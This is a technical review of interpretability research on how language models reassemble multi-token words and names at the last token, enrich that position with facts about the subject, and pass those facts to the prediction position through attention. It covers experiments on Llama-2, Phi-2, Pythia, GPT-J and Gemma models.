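*From Tokens to Words* tested how much of a word the model can recover from its last piece, mainly in Llama-2-7b. In the first experiment, the researchers split words that are normally single tokens into two to five pieces, then found the token embedding closest to the hidden state at the last piece. From layer 8 on, this was usually the original word, and the match rate peaked at more than 80 percent at layer 15. For 93.2 percent of words, the original word was the closest match in at least one layer. For words with typing errors, such as two swapped letters, the match rate peaked at about 40 percent.

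A word that the tokenizer always splits has no embedding of its own to compare with. For these words, the researchers took the state at the word's last token and inserted it in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". To succeed, the model had to write every token of the word from that state alone. For "unhappiness", it had to write "un", "h" and "appiness" from the state at "appiness".

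Llama-2-7b repeated 64 percent of words correctly when given states from layers 5 to 7. The rate climbed steeply from about layer 3, peaked at layer 7 and then declined. The model repeated 77.4 percent of words correctly from at least one layer. The run that produced these states included the 100 tokens before each word, which could have helped the model guess, but the rates were only slightly lower without them.

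A separate test suggests that this state depends on the word being complete. The researchers made nonwords by shuffling tokens between real words, keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A classifier compared the state at the last token with the four most similar known examples, and distinguished words from nonwords with 89 percent accuracy at layer 13. It reached only 61 percent when it used the second-to-last token of longer words, although those tokens also came from common sequences.

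The researchers then looked for the source of the word in the MLPs. They split words such as "eating" before the suffix and found that in about 5 percent of layers, the MLP output at "ing" resembled the whole word. Removing those outputs cut the recovery rate from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference. Some of this drop comes from the test itself, because subtracting the vectors most like "eating" leaves a state less like "eating".

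A second version avoids that problem by measuring how often the model can name the capitals of countries whose names the researchers had split in two. It answered 88 percent correctly with all its MLP outputs, 74 percent when the researchers removed outputs at random, and 41 percent when they removed outputs that resembled the country's name. The model therefore seems to use the reassembled word.

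#### Prefixes come first

Part of a word can become recoverable at an earlier layer than the whole word. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used a similar repetition prompt with Qwen3-30B-A3B and words from fourteen languages. They tested whether the model could repeat each stretch of tokens within a word, as well as the whole word. The name "Layla" is split into the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". The model could write "Lay" from the state at "ay" after the first layer, but could write "Layla" from the state at "la" only after the fifth.

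Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model merges a word's tokens progressively, forming intermediate pieces on the way. But the pattern also fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that Llama-2-7B needs about three more layers for three tokens than for two. On that reading, "Lay" appears before "Layla" because it is shorter, and the model need not build "Layla" from it. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by disrupting the state at "ay" after "Lay" has formed and checking whether "Layla" still appears.

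In languages with little training data, at least a third of the words were never recovered. But some failures are weak evidence about the hidden state, because a word can also count as missing when the model did not follow the prompt. Mehta and colleagues inspected outputs from two smaller Qwen models and found that about 90 percent of those from the 2-billion-parameter model followed the repetition format, compared with about 65 percent from the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model often wrote unrelated text or began to reason about the task.

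### Writing out whole names

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, replaced the written instruction with a trained one. They took the state at the last token of a name and fed it to the model as if it were a word embedding, together with a second vector that prompts the model to write the name. They trained one such "task vector", θ, for each layer l, choosing it to maximise

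Σ log P(name | z, θ)

where z is the state from layer l and the sum runs over the names in the training data. The model's own weights stayed fixed. For Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 32 layers, a task vector has 2,560 entries. That is far too few to store the spellings of the 7,820 different names in the training set, so the spelling has to come from the state or from the model's weights.

The names came from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of sentences with labelled people, places and organisations. Most names in it have two or three tokens, and some have as many as twelve. Only exact matches counted, so writing "New York City" for "NYC" was a failure.

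| Phi-2's task | State only | State and source text |
|---|---|---|
| Write the name | about 65% | 93% |
| Write a random three-token sequence | 9% | 19% |

Pythia-6.9B and Phi-3 also reached about 65 percent without the source text. States from the middle layers worked best. When the source text is available, the model can copy the name once it has found where the name begins and ends. Adding the text raised the rate at layer 20 of Phi-2 from 64 to 93 percent. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token's state does not, in general, contain the whole name.

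The 65 percent looks less impressive given that Phi-2 also wrote 33 percent of the names correctly from the input embedding of the last token alone. No attention has taken place at that point, so the vector contains nothing about earlier tokens. Some of these successes must be names with only one token, which make up about an eighth of the test set, and the model can presumably guess the rest from their endings. Perhaps half of the successes in the middle layers would therefore have been possible without any information from earlier tokens.

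#### Familiar names and random sequences

Morand and colleagues grouped the names by length and by how often they occur in the Pile. Frequency mattered more than the number of tokens, although rare names also tend to be longer. The state at the last token was often enough to recover a common name, almost as if the name were a single item in the vocabulary, but rare names were much harder to recover.

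Morand and colleagues found that a model can write almost any name of reasonable length from a single vector. They started from random noise and optimised the vector until the model wrote the chosen name. A hidden state could therefore hold the tokens of a rare name in a form the model can read, so lack of space does not explain why the model usually leaves them out. The model can attend to the original tokens whenever it needs them.

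The random sequences in the table, which always ended at the end of a word, were a control. If the last state only recorded recent tokens, the model should have been able to write out any three tokens ending at that position. Morand and colleagues trained new task vectors for these sequences, and the best result was 9 percent. They take this as strong evidence that models represent names in a special way.

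The control is weaker than the gap between 65 and 9 percent suggests. Even with the source text in view, the model reproduced only 19 percent of the random three-token sequences. Unlike a name, a random sequence has no natural beginning, so the model has to count back three tokens, which it evidently does badly. The 9 percent therefore probably underestimates how much information about ordinary preceding tokens can be recovered from the state. A fairer control would use sequences that have clear boundaries but that the model doesn't already know, such as invented names.

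Morand and colleagues also looked for a layer that completes the name. They removed the output of one attention or MLP block at a time in Phi-2 and compared the resulting state with the original. Outside the first layer, removing any single block changed the state little. *From Tokens to Words* found a large effect from removing MLP outputs, but it selected outputs that resembled the whole word and measured whether the word was still present, not how much the whole state changed.

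### Averaging over the tokens of a name

If the last token's state lacks some of the spelling, the states at earlier tokens may supply it. Morand and colleagues tested this by averaging the states at all n tokens of a name:

average state = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

Phi-2 wrote 51 percent of names correctly from the average of their tokens' input embeddings, compared with 33 percent from the last token's embedding. Averaging also worked better than using the last token at later layers, both with and without the source text.

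An average of input embeddings contains every token but not their order. Phi-2 wrote the letters of "ITALY" in the wrong order, as "YALIT". Gong and colleagues make the same point with "black hole" and "hole black", whose token vectors have the same average. The model apparently has to infer the order from what it has learned about which names exist. In later layers the states may also help, because each one also reflects the tokens before it.

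The last token's state in the middle layers reached up to 64 percent, still better than the averaged embeddings. It therefore contains information beyond a mixture of the name's tokens.

#### Spelling improves and meaning suffers

Averaging had the opposite effect when the task was to get from one thing to a related one, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France. Morand and colleagues fitted a linear map from landmarks' states to their countries' states with only 50 examples, then had Phi-2 write the country's name from the result. With last-token states, 74 percent of the answers were exactly right, and averaged states did worse.

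The results suggest that a name's spelling is spread over all its positions, while its meaning is concentrated at the last one. The state at "Space" identifies that token but not the tower, so adding it to the average improves the spelling but dilutes the information about the tower from the state at "le". The probe results also fit this, because a name's tokens stay much more readable at its earlier positions than at its last.

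When Morand and colleagues trained a linear layer to "clean" the states before the model read them, the spelling also improved and the landmark results also got worse. So better spelling can come with a loss of meaning even without averaging, probably because cleaning keeps what helps the model write the name and discards other information. But fifty examples are few for fitting a map between vectors with 2,560 entries, and part of the loss may reflect how easily each kind of state fits such a map.

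*From Tokens to Words* makes another comparison that favours the last token for meaning. The researchers added new vocabulary entries to Llama-2-7b so that it could process a multi-token word as one token. They built each entry from either the last token's hidden state or the average of the word's token embeddings, then adjusted the new entries in a short training run. On English Wikipedia text, the original model predicted 52.2 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 51.9 percent using entries from the last token's state and 47.3 percent using averaged embeddings. In Arabic, where the tokenizer splits words into more tokens, the figures were 53.5, 53.2 and 21.1 percent, in the same order.

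Positions after a word's last token evidently also hold information about which word it was. Gong and colleagues split each of 500 single-token words in two and placed it in a prompt that continued with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." They built a vector for the word from the states in that sentence. In five models, this vector picked out the right word from all 500 in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases, compared with 23.4 to 66.8 percent for the average of the two fragments' vectors.

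### Why a model can write a name that a probe cannot read

By about layer 10 of Llama-2-7b, the probes of Feucht and colleagues can no longer recover most of a name's tokens from the state at its last token. Yet the model can often write a whole word from the state at that word's last token. Both results make sense if the state comes to identify the Space Needle without storing the tokens "Space", "Need" and "le", and the model then produces those tokens from memory.

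Writing the name is also an easier test than probing for its later tokens. Gong and colleagues gave models a sentence that hinted at a concept, along with the concept's first token, and the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9 percent of cases. Once a model has written "Space", it can use that word together with the state to write "Need". A probe for "Need" has to read it from the state alone, using a single matrix.

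The effect of frequency supports this explanation, since a model can spell from memory only the names it has learned. Some of the errors that Phi-2 made when it had only the state from layer 15 also support it, because they preserve the subject's identity, or at least the kind of person, but not the spelling. For "Rangoon" it wrote "Yangon", the newer name of the same city, and for the South Korean footballer Kim Pan Keun it wrote "Lee Dong-kook", who is another South Korean footballer.

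The task vectors can also produce names that are not in the text. When Phi-2 processed "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the state at "Lights" yielded "City of Lights" at layer 6 and "Paris" at layer 26. At "landmark", the last layer yielded "Eiffel Tower". A record of the input tokens could not have supplied "Paris" or "Eiffel Tower", so in such cases the model must be working from meaning.

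Other errors suggest that the state still holds some of the name's spelling. Phi-2 wrote "GLIS" for "IGLS", "Hlad" for "Lahd" and "WAWRZAWA" for "WARSAW". A state that held only the identity of Warsaw would not explain the last string or its capital letters. For names it does not know well, the model seems to keep some information about the fragments but lose their order. These errors come from a list of twenty examples, too few to show how common each kind is.

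More powerful methods for reading hidden states have not settled how much of the spelling remains. Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from a single hidden state. A language model that saw only the reconstructed text answered 44 percent of questions about currencies and 49 percent of questions about athletes' sports. The figures for Patchscopes were 31 and 73 percent. The reconstructions contain much of the input, but a trained reconstructor can also supply a familiar name from its own knowledge.

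The larger gap is that nobody has measured both effects on the same names in the same model. Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama models, and Morand and colleagues tested only Pythia and Phi. Llama-2-7b links the two lines of work, but its word recovery peaks at layer 7 and then declines, and the peak comes before probe accuracy has finished dropping. Word recovery and probe accuracy might therefore decline together. The decline in recovery could also come from the repetition prompt, which inserts every state at the input and may suit early layers best. Training task vectors for each layer of Llama-2-7b would help separate these possibilities.

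Invented names would test the explanation most clearly. If the model could write a new three-token name from its last state at layer 15 as reliably as it writes "Space Needle", it could not be relying on memory, and the state would have to hold the tokens in some form that the probes miss. Pairs of names for the same place would provide another test. If the state holds only which place is meant, the model should write its default name for the city from both the "Rangoon" state and the "Yangon" state. If it reliably writes the name used in the text, the state must also hold some information about how that name was spelled.

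## How facts about the subject are added at its last token

A hidden state that identifies the Space Needle may still contain nothing about Seattle. The model has to retrieve the city either at "le", the last token of the name, or later in the prompt. Geva and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J begin retrieving facts about a subject at its last token, a process they call subject enrichment.

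The state at "le" cannot depend on later words, so the model retrieves any facts it adds there before it processes the words that show whether the tower's city, height or architect is relevant. Enrichment at "le" should therefore add many facts at once, most of them irrelevant to the prompt.

### The attributes rate

Geva and colleagues took the hidden state at the last subject token in earlier layers and translated it into words with the matrix that the model normally uses to score possible next tokens. The highest-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. For the American football player Joe Montana, they included "NFL" and "quarterback" at layer 22 of GPT-J.

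To measure this over many subjects, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention each subject by name, split them into tokens, and dropped common words and very short tokens. This left about 1,100 related tokens per subject. The attributes rate is then

attributes rate = (number of the 50 top-scoring tokens that are in the subject's related set) / 50

Each model was tested on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent in both models. In the middle and upper layers, the rate was much higher at this token than at the first subject token, at the token after the subject, or at the prediction position.

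The rise also appears in individual subjects. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL were mostly uninformative, such as "Jr" and "era". By layer 35, they included "NHL", "Rangers" and "Canucks".

The rate measures whether a state relates to the right topic, not whether it contains the right facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The answer to the prompt was usually not near the top. When a later attention layer extracted the answer, its average rank at the last subject token was about 1,000 out of roughly 50,000 tokens, although a few answers ranked much further down could account for much of that average.

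The output matrix is also less reliable for early layers, which may represent "hockey" differently from the last layer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it cannot explain the whole rise, because the rate was still increasing in the last few layers, where the matrix is most reliable. Some of the slow rise could still come from the model converting facts it retrieved much earlier into a form closer to its output.

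### Which parts of the model add the facts

Some associations are already in the token embeddings, before any layer has run. The embedding of "iPod" alone, for instance, contains a lot of information about "iPod Classic". Geva and colleagues calculated the attributes rate for these embeddings.

| Vector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Best single token of the subject | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Average of the subject's token embeddings | 4.1% | 11.5% |
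| State at the last subject token, upper layers | nearly 50% | nearly 50% |

The rate in the first row is a high estimate because it uses the highest-scoring token for each subject. It is still well below the rate that the last subject token reaches later.

To find out what adds the rest, they set either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs to zero at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88 percent on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 percent.

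As in causal tracing, "le" may still need a lot from the rest of the name even though blocking attention has a small effect. Attention outside the ten blocked layers can still bring in information from the earlier tokens, and the rate also counts words that fit the last token alone. The MLP figure may be somewhat too high, because removing ten MLP outputs gives later layers a state unlike any they received in training.

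Geva and colleagues also looked at what individual MLP neurons add. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, one neuron in layer 4 promoted "violin", "opera" and "composer". For the English footballer Mark Walters, one in layer 10 promoted "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds". These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that a single neuron often contributes a broad theme and specific facts come from many neurons together.

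Another experiment tested whether the model relies on the enriched state. When later attention layers received the subject's early-layer states instead of the current ones, they picked out the correct answer up to 50 percent less often, so the model relies on something the intervening layers add. That could be the subject's identity as well as facts about it, because the early states have not yet fully combined the name's tokens.

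### Athletes and their sports

Nanda and colleagues traced one kind of fact through individual layers and neurons. They asked Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers (numbered from 0 here), for the sports of 1,500 athletes who each played baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a line to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

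The researchers at Google DeepMind kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. This threshold should have removed many lucky guesses, but some probably remained, since a model choosing at random among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

They built a probe for the three sports from the model's weights by combining the output matrix with an attention head in layer 16 that usually attends to the last token of the athlete's name. Then they simplified the model step by step and checked how often the probe still gave the right sport.

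| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% (by selection) |
| Probe on the last name token at layer 16 | 98% |
| Probe at layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name without the golf example, no attention from layer 2 on, probe at layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% |

Accuracy had almost levelled off by layer 8. The model looked up the sport even when it received only the name, with no mention of sport. Removing attention from layers 0 and 1 severely damaged the lookup, but removing it from layer 2 on made little difference. So the model first gathers the name's tokens at the last position, and then finds the sport mainly through a stack of MLPs.

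The probe always reads the last token of the name, but the attention head sometimes attends to an earlier one. Google DeepMind suggests that the model recognises some athletes before their names end and looks up their sport at that earlier token. If so, the important position is where the name becomes recognisable, as with "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

#### Why adding the tokens is not enough

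For names with two tokens, the team could reduce the work of the first two layers to a sum:

x = f(first token) + g(last token) + c

Here x is the state that enters layer 2 at the last name token, c is a constant, and f and g each assign a fixed vector to every token in the vocabulary. Attention brings in the first token's vector. Because f and g use different directions, "Duncan" as a first name is represented differently from "Duncan" as a surname.

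A sum like this cannot support reliable recall on its own. Suppose that a linear probe w scores how strongly x indicates basketball. Then

w·x(Michael Jordan) + w·x(Tim Duncan) = w·x(Michael Duncan) + w·x(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same name vectors. If the two real players score high, at least one of the two recombined names must score as high as their average. The model needs a nonlinear step to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 provide it. With the sum as input, these five MLPs were enough to identify the sport of 86 percent of the two-token athletes.

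#### One neuron for each combination

The simplest way to recognise a pair of tokens is a neuron that computes

max(0, [first token is "Michael"] + [last token is "Jordan"] − 1)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The result is 1 only for "Michael Jordan". Names could share neurons, as the compound words in Gurnee and colleagues' study did, with each neuron passing on everything the model knows about the people it responds to.

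Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this idea, and all three failed. Cutting the connections between the MLPs did considerable damage, especially for connections from layer 2, although the MLPs would not need one another's results if each neuron worked directly from the two tokens. The neurons' effects were also nearly uncorrelated across nine facts about Michael Jordan, except between the year of his NBA draft and a year in which he played at the Olympics. If the idea were right, the same neurons would have mattered for every fact about him.

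The third test measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to the separate tokens would predict:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other last name) + E(other first name, other last name)

E is the neuron's average activation for each kind of name. The excess is zero if the neuron just adds the effects of the two tokens, and positive if it responds to their combination. For the median neuron among those that directly affected the sport, about 23 percent of the excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so earlier MLPs must have partly combined the tokens.

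#### Hash and lookup

The team's other hypothesis is named after hash functions in computing, which turn similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. On this account, the first few MLPs scramble the sum until the vectors for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" have almost nothing in common. Later MLPs can then look up the scrambled vectors. For example, a neuron could respond to the vectors of all known baseball players without responding to recombinations of their names.

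Two results contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, which predicts that the scrambling layers should reveal nothing new about the sport and should process real athletes and made-up names alike. Probes trained on 80 percent of the athletes and tested on the rest improved fairly steadily from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. MLP outputs were larger for real athletes than for names made by recombining their first and last names, and this difference already appeared in layer 1.

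A weaker version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, has some support. Google DeepMind measured how far the equality between real and recombined names breaks down. The breakdown was 60 to 70 percent complete for most MLP outputs. In the hidden states, it rose from about 30 percent after layer 2 to 50 percent after layer 6.

The researchers also found a neuron in layer 5 that distinguished baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly strengthened an existing baseball signal, and it also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

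The weaker version is hard to refute, because almost any gradual improvement across layers could be a mixture of scrambling and lookup. The strong version was also unlikely from the start, because even if a layer began as a pure scrambler, further training would probably adjust it to make known names stand out.

#### Why the team stopped

After about six or seven person-months, the team gave up on explaining the lookup neuron by neuron, mainly because memorisation may have no meaningful steps to find. Nothing about the name "George Brett" implies baseball, and knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict Brett's. A network can store a list of athletes and their sports in many ways, and nothing in training favours one that people can read.

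The researchers recommend treating the early MLPs as a lookup table that produces a "multi-token embedding", a vector for the whole name, and studying what that vector represents. This seems reasonable, but the evidence that the lookup can't be understood is weak. They studied only 1,500 facts, while the five MLPs have about 10,000 neurons each, and Pythia has learned many other things that the same neurons must also handle. They also hadn't tried sparse autoencoders, which later work used to find features of known and unknown names.

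Their probe found the sport much earlier than the attributes rate might suggest. Its accuracy levelled off a quarter of the way through Pythia, whereas the attributes rate in GPT-2 XL rose until the upper layers. The models and facts differ, but the result fits the suspicion that the output matrix misses facts that are already present. In Llama-2-7b, which also has 32 layers, a name's tokens become hard to read at around layer 10, roughly where facts become available in Pythia. Measuring both in the same model would show whether one change follows the other.

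### Reading facts with a linear map

If a state contains many facts, later layers need a way to pick out the right one. In many cases a single linear map is a good description of how they do it, according to Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They wrote it as

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Here, s is the state at the last subject token in a middle layer, and LRE(s) estimates o, the last-layer state at the prediction position. Each relation, such as "plays the instrument", has its own matrix W and vector b. The constant β is the same for all relations in a model and corrects a tendency to underestimate changes in o.

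To obtain W, they measured how small changes in s change o, which gives a matrix of derivatives:

W = average of ∂o/∂s

b = average of (o − (∂o/∂s)s)

Each average covers only eight example subjects. They then applied the map to new subjects, such as Miles Davis, and checked whether its top token matched the full model's, which for Miles Davis is "trumpet".

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For almost half, the map agreed with the model on more than 60 percent of subjects. It did much worse when applied to the subject's input embedding, as expected if the early layers add the facts. But for companies' chief executives, no linear method they tried exceeded 6 percent agreement, although GPT-J answered correctly for 69 companies. Relations whose answers are names of people or companies were generally the hardest. The researchers suggest that there may be too many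 possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly.

They also ran the map backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they changed his state by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o′ is the last-layer state for a guitarist and W⁻¹ is an approximate inverse. Relations with accurate maps also tended to allow successful edits, with a correlation of 0.84. The directions that the map picks out therefore affect the model's answer.

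The map can find a fact even when the model outputs a different answer. In one experiment, each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. The model ranked the true answer first only 2 percent of the time, while the map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54 percent of the time.

#### Is the answer in the state or in the map?

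A successful map does not prove that s contains the answer. W summarises everything between the subject and the output, including facts that later attention heads hold in their weights. W could therefore act as a lookup table, turning a vector that identifies Miles Davis into "trumpet". The eight examples don't rule this out, because the derivatives come from a model that has already learned about the other subjects.

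A probe trained separately from the model avoids this problem if it is tested on subjects left out of its training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained such probes for five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B. Each probe mapped the state at the last subject token to the output vector of the answer's first token. They trained it on 80 percent of the subjects for a relation and tested it on the rest.

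They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right token comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. At the best layers, the probes averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. These scores are high, since each probe had to rank the whole vocabulary. For people, however, the input embedding of the last token already gave 0.44. A surname can be a clue to someone's native language or birthplace, so part of the score comes from the name itself.

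They also tested three of the models on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that each model had learned. The probes ranked the right token first 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always choosing the most common answer. This is the best evidence so far that facts can also be read from the last subject token in newer models, though it does not show that the models use the information the probes read.

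The probes worked best about 50 to 80 percent of the way through the network, and in the Wikipedia test their accuracy fell only slightly in the last layer. This casts doubt on Hernandez and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-J erases facts about the subject after layer 17 in favor of predicting the next word. They proposed this to explain why their map for athletes' sports worked from layers 7 to 17 and then failed abruptly.

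A simpler explanation is that, in late layers, few or no attention heads remain that could carry a change at the subject to the prediction position, so the derivatives in W shrink towards zero whatever the state contains. The map kept working in late layers when the sport came directly after the name. The last subject token is then also the prediction position, so no information has to move between positions.

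#### How one vector can hold many facts

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a vector could hold several facts about a subject at once. In their toy model, each subject is a single token, and its embedding contains a separate code for the answer to each relation. A small MLP passes on the code for the relation in the prompt and suppresses the others. They proved that a one-layer model can recall every fact about N subjects and R relations with vectors of only

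6R log N + 1

entries. The number of entries grows in proportion to the number of relations, but only very slowly with the number of subjects.

Trained networks behaved similarly. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, networks with learned embeddings memorised every fact using vectors of 128 entries, while those with fixed random embeddings needed 512. The researchers then rewrote the subjects' embeddings to encode new random facts. The MLP recalled many of these facts without further training, so it had learned to select answers rather than store them.

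A real model cannot put everything about the Space Needle into one embedding, because the name has several tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that middle layers may build the equivalent vector for such names. Their proof doesn't cover this case, but it shows that adding many facts before any are needed need not take much space.

### Names the model does not know

These experiments all focus on facts the model can recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compares them with cases where the model can't. It uses sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

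Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then looked at the last token of each name for features that were active almost only for known names or almost only for unknown ones.

Ferrando and colleagues found some features that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. The best features work for all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Features separated familiar from unfamiliar names increasingly well up to about layer 9, after which the separation levelled off. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. As in the athlete study, early attention heads in Gemma 2 gather information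 about the name at its last token.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, while strengthening random features did not. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in larger models. To strengthen a feature, the researchers added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. They added it at the end of the question as well as at the name, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the last subject token.

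#### Rare names

A model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Linear probes separated famous from invented names almost perfectly in every model, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. But the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest for only 19. Small models typically recognised the athlete but added achievements that never happened.

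*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) later found that recognition also comes in degrees. In models trained extensively on Polish, the probe's score was higher for Polish subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more views. In the largest Bielik model, the rank correlation between score and page views was 0.57, and the model answered 6 percent of questions correctly for the least viewed subjects and 68 percent for the most viewed. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the score separated real from invented names but hardly varied with popularity.

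The main results of both studies come from states at the end of the question, although the first study also recorded states at the last subject token. The results therefore do not show how much of the information is already at that token. They do suggest that for a rare name, a model may recognise the subject and add a few general associations but no reliable details. The existing measurements of the attributes rate cannot test this, because Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models answered correctly.

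#### Fictional and shared names

Fictional names can be as familiar to a model as real ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore distinguishes the names of characters from well-known fiction, which probably appeared in a model's training data, from synthetic names, which did not. "Iron Man" is one of the familiar names, since GPT-2 XL adds "Marvel" and "Stark" to it much as it adds hockey teams to "Mark Messier".

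An invented name made of ordinary parts can still produce associations. "Michael Duncan" combines pieces of two basketball players' names, and the sum that enters Pythia's layer 2 contains both pieces. The MLPs weaken the resemblance to those players but don't remove it completely, so the model may associate the invented person with basketball.

A different problem arises when people share a name, as the basketball player Michael Jordan does with a well-known computer scientist. If a text begins "Michael Jordan, the computer scientist", the state at "Jordan" is the same as if the text were about the basketball player, because the description comes later. The athlete team guesses that the model either ignores the less famous person or retrieves a mixture of facts and sorts them out afterwards, but did not test this. One could compare the state at "Jordan" when "computer scientist" comes before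 the name with the state when it comes after. If facts about the computer scientist appeared at "Jordan" only when the description came first, the model would have to correct the basketball facts at a later position when the description came after the name.

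## How the fact travels to the prediction

The model can move the information it has gathered about the Space Needle at "le" to the prediction position, "downtown", only through attention. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention between chosen positions over a range of layers and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became.

### Blocking attention to the name

Their method, attention knockout, extends a rule that the model already applies to later positions. Before a head turns its scores into weights, it adds a mask M:

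weight(r, c) = softmax over c of [score(r, c) + M(r, c)]

Here r is the position that attends and c is a position it could attend to. M is normally 0 for earlier positions and −∞ for later ones, and a score of −∞ gives a weight of zero. To stop "downtown" from attending to "le", the experimenter sets M("downtown", "le") to −∞ in every head of the chosen layers.

The remaining weights then grow, because they must still add up to one. If a head gave 0.7 to "le", 0.2 to "The" and 0.1 to "is", it now gives 0.67 to "The" and 0.33 to "is". The prediction position loses one input and receives more of the others, so some of the damage may come from the extra input.

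Attention knockout leaves the name intact and tests whether the prediction depends on a particular connection at particular layers, whereas causal tracing corrupts the name and tests whether restoring one state is enough to recover the prediction. The two methods can therefore point to different layers without contradicting each other. For example, restoring "le" at layer 15 can help even if no head reads it until layer 30, because the information stays at "le" through the layers in between.

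Using the same CounterFact prompts as for the attributes rate, Geva and colleagues blocked attention in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention from the prediction position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The prediction position therefore seems to receive information about which attribute to predict before it receives information about the subject. Subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject began the prompt or came later.

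Part of the 60 percent drop has little to do with the subject. GPT models depend heavily on the first position of the input, whatever token is there, and many CounterFact prompts begin with the subject. When the researchers left the first position open, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40 percent. That figure may be slightly too low, because in prompts that begin with the subject, the first token of its name stayed open.

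The method tests only direct connections. Information about the tower could already have moved from "le" to "is" or "in", and could still reach "downtown" from there. It could also have reached "downtown" before the blocked layers. Blocking several layers at once reduces this leakage but doesn't remove it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found that the layers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B need to get an attribute from an entity's state often aren't consecutive. They also found that the process is redundant, so backups may hide part of a knockout's effect.

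#### Which token of the name matters

To find out which subject token supplies the information, Geva and colleagues blocked attention to all but one of the subject tokens in GPT-2 XL. The prediction usually survived when they left only the last subject token open. When they left open only the first token or the one before the last, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent.

This is more direct evidence for the last subject token's role than causal tracing, because it adds no noise and leaves the states unchanged. It shows where the prediction position gets information about the subject, but not whether that information is already the answer or only the subject's identity.

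### Heads that extract the fact

To see whether attention delivers the answer itself, the researchers took the output of each attention layer at the prediction position and translated it into words with the model's output matrix. If the top word matched the model's final answer, they counted it as an extraction. Attention outputs produced an extraction in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7 percent in GPT-J. For MLP outputs, the figures were 31.3 and 41 percent, respectively.

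They then repeated the test while blocking attention from the prediction position.

| Blocked positions | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All tokens outside the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the last subject token and the prediction position | 44.4% | 34.8% |

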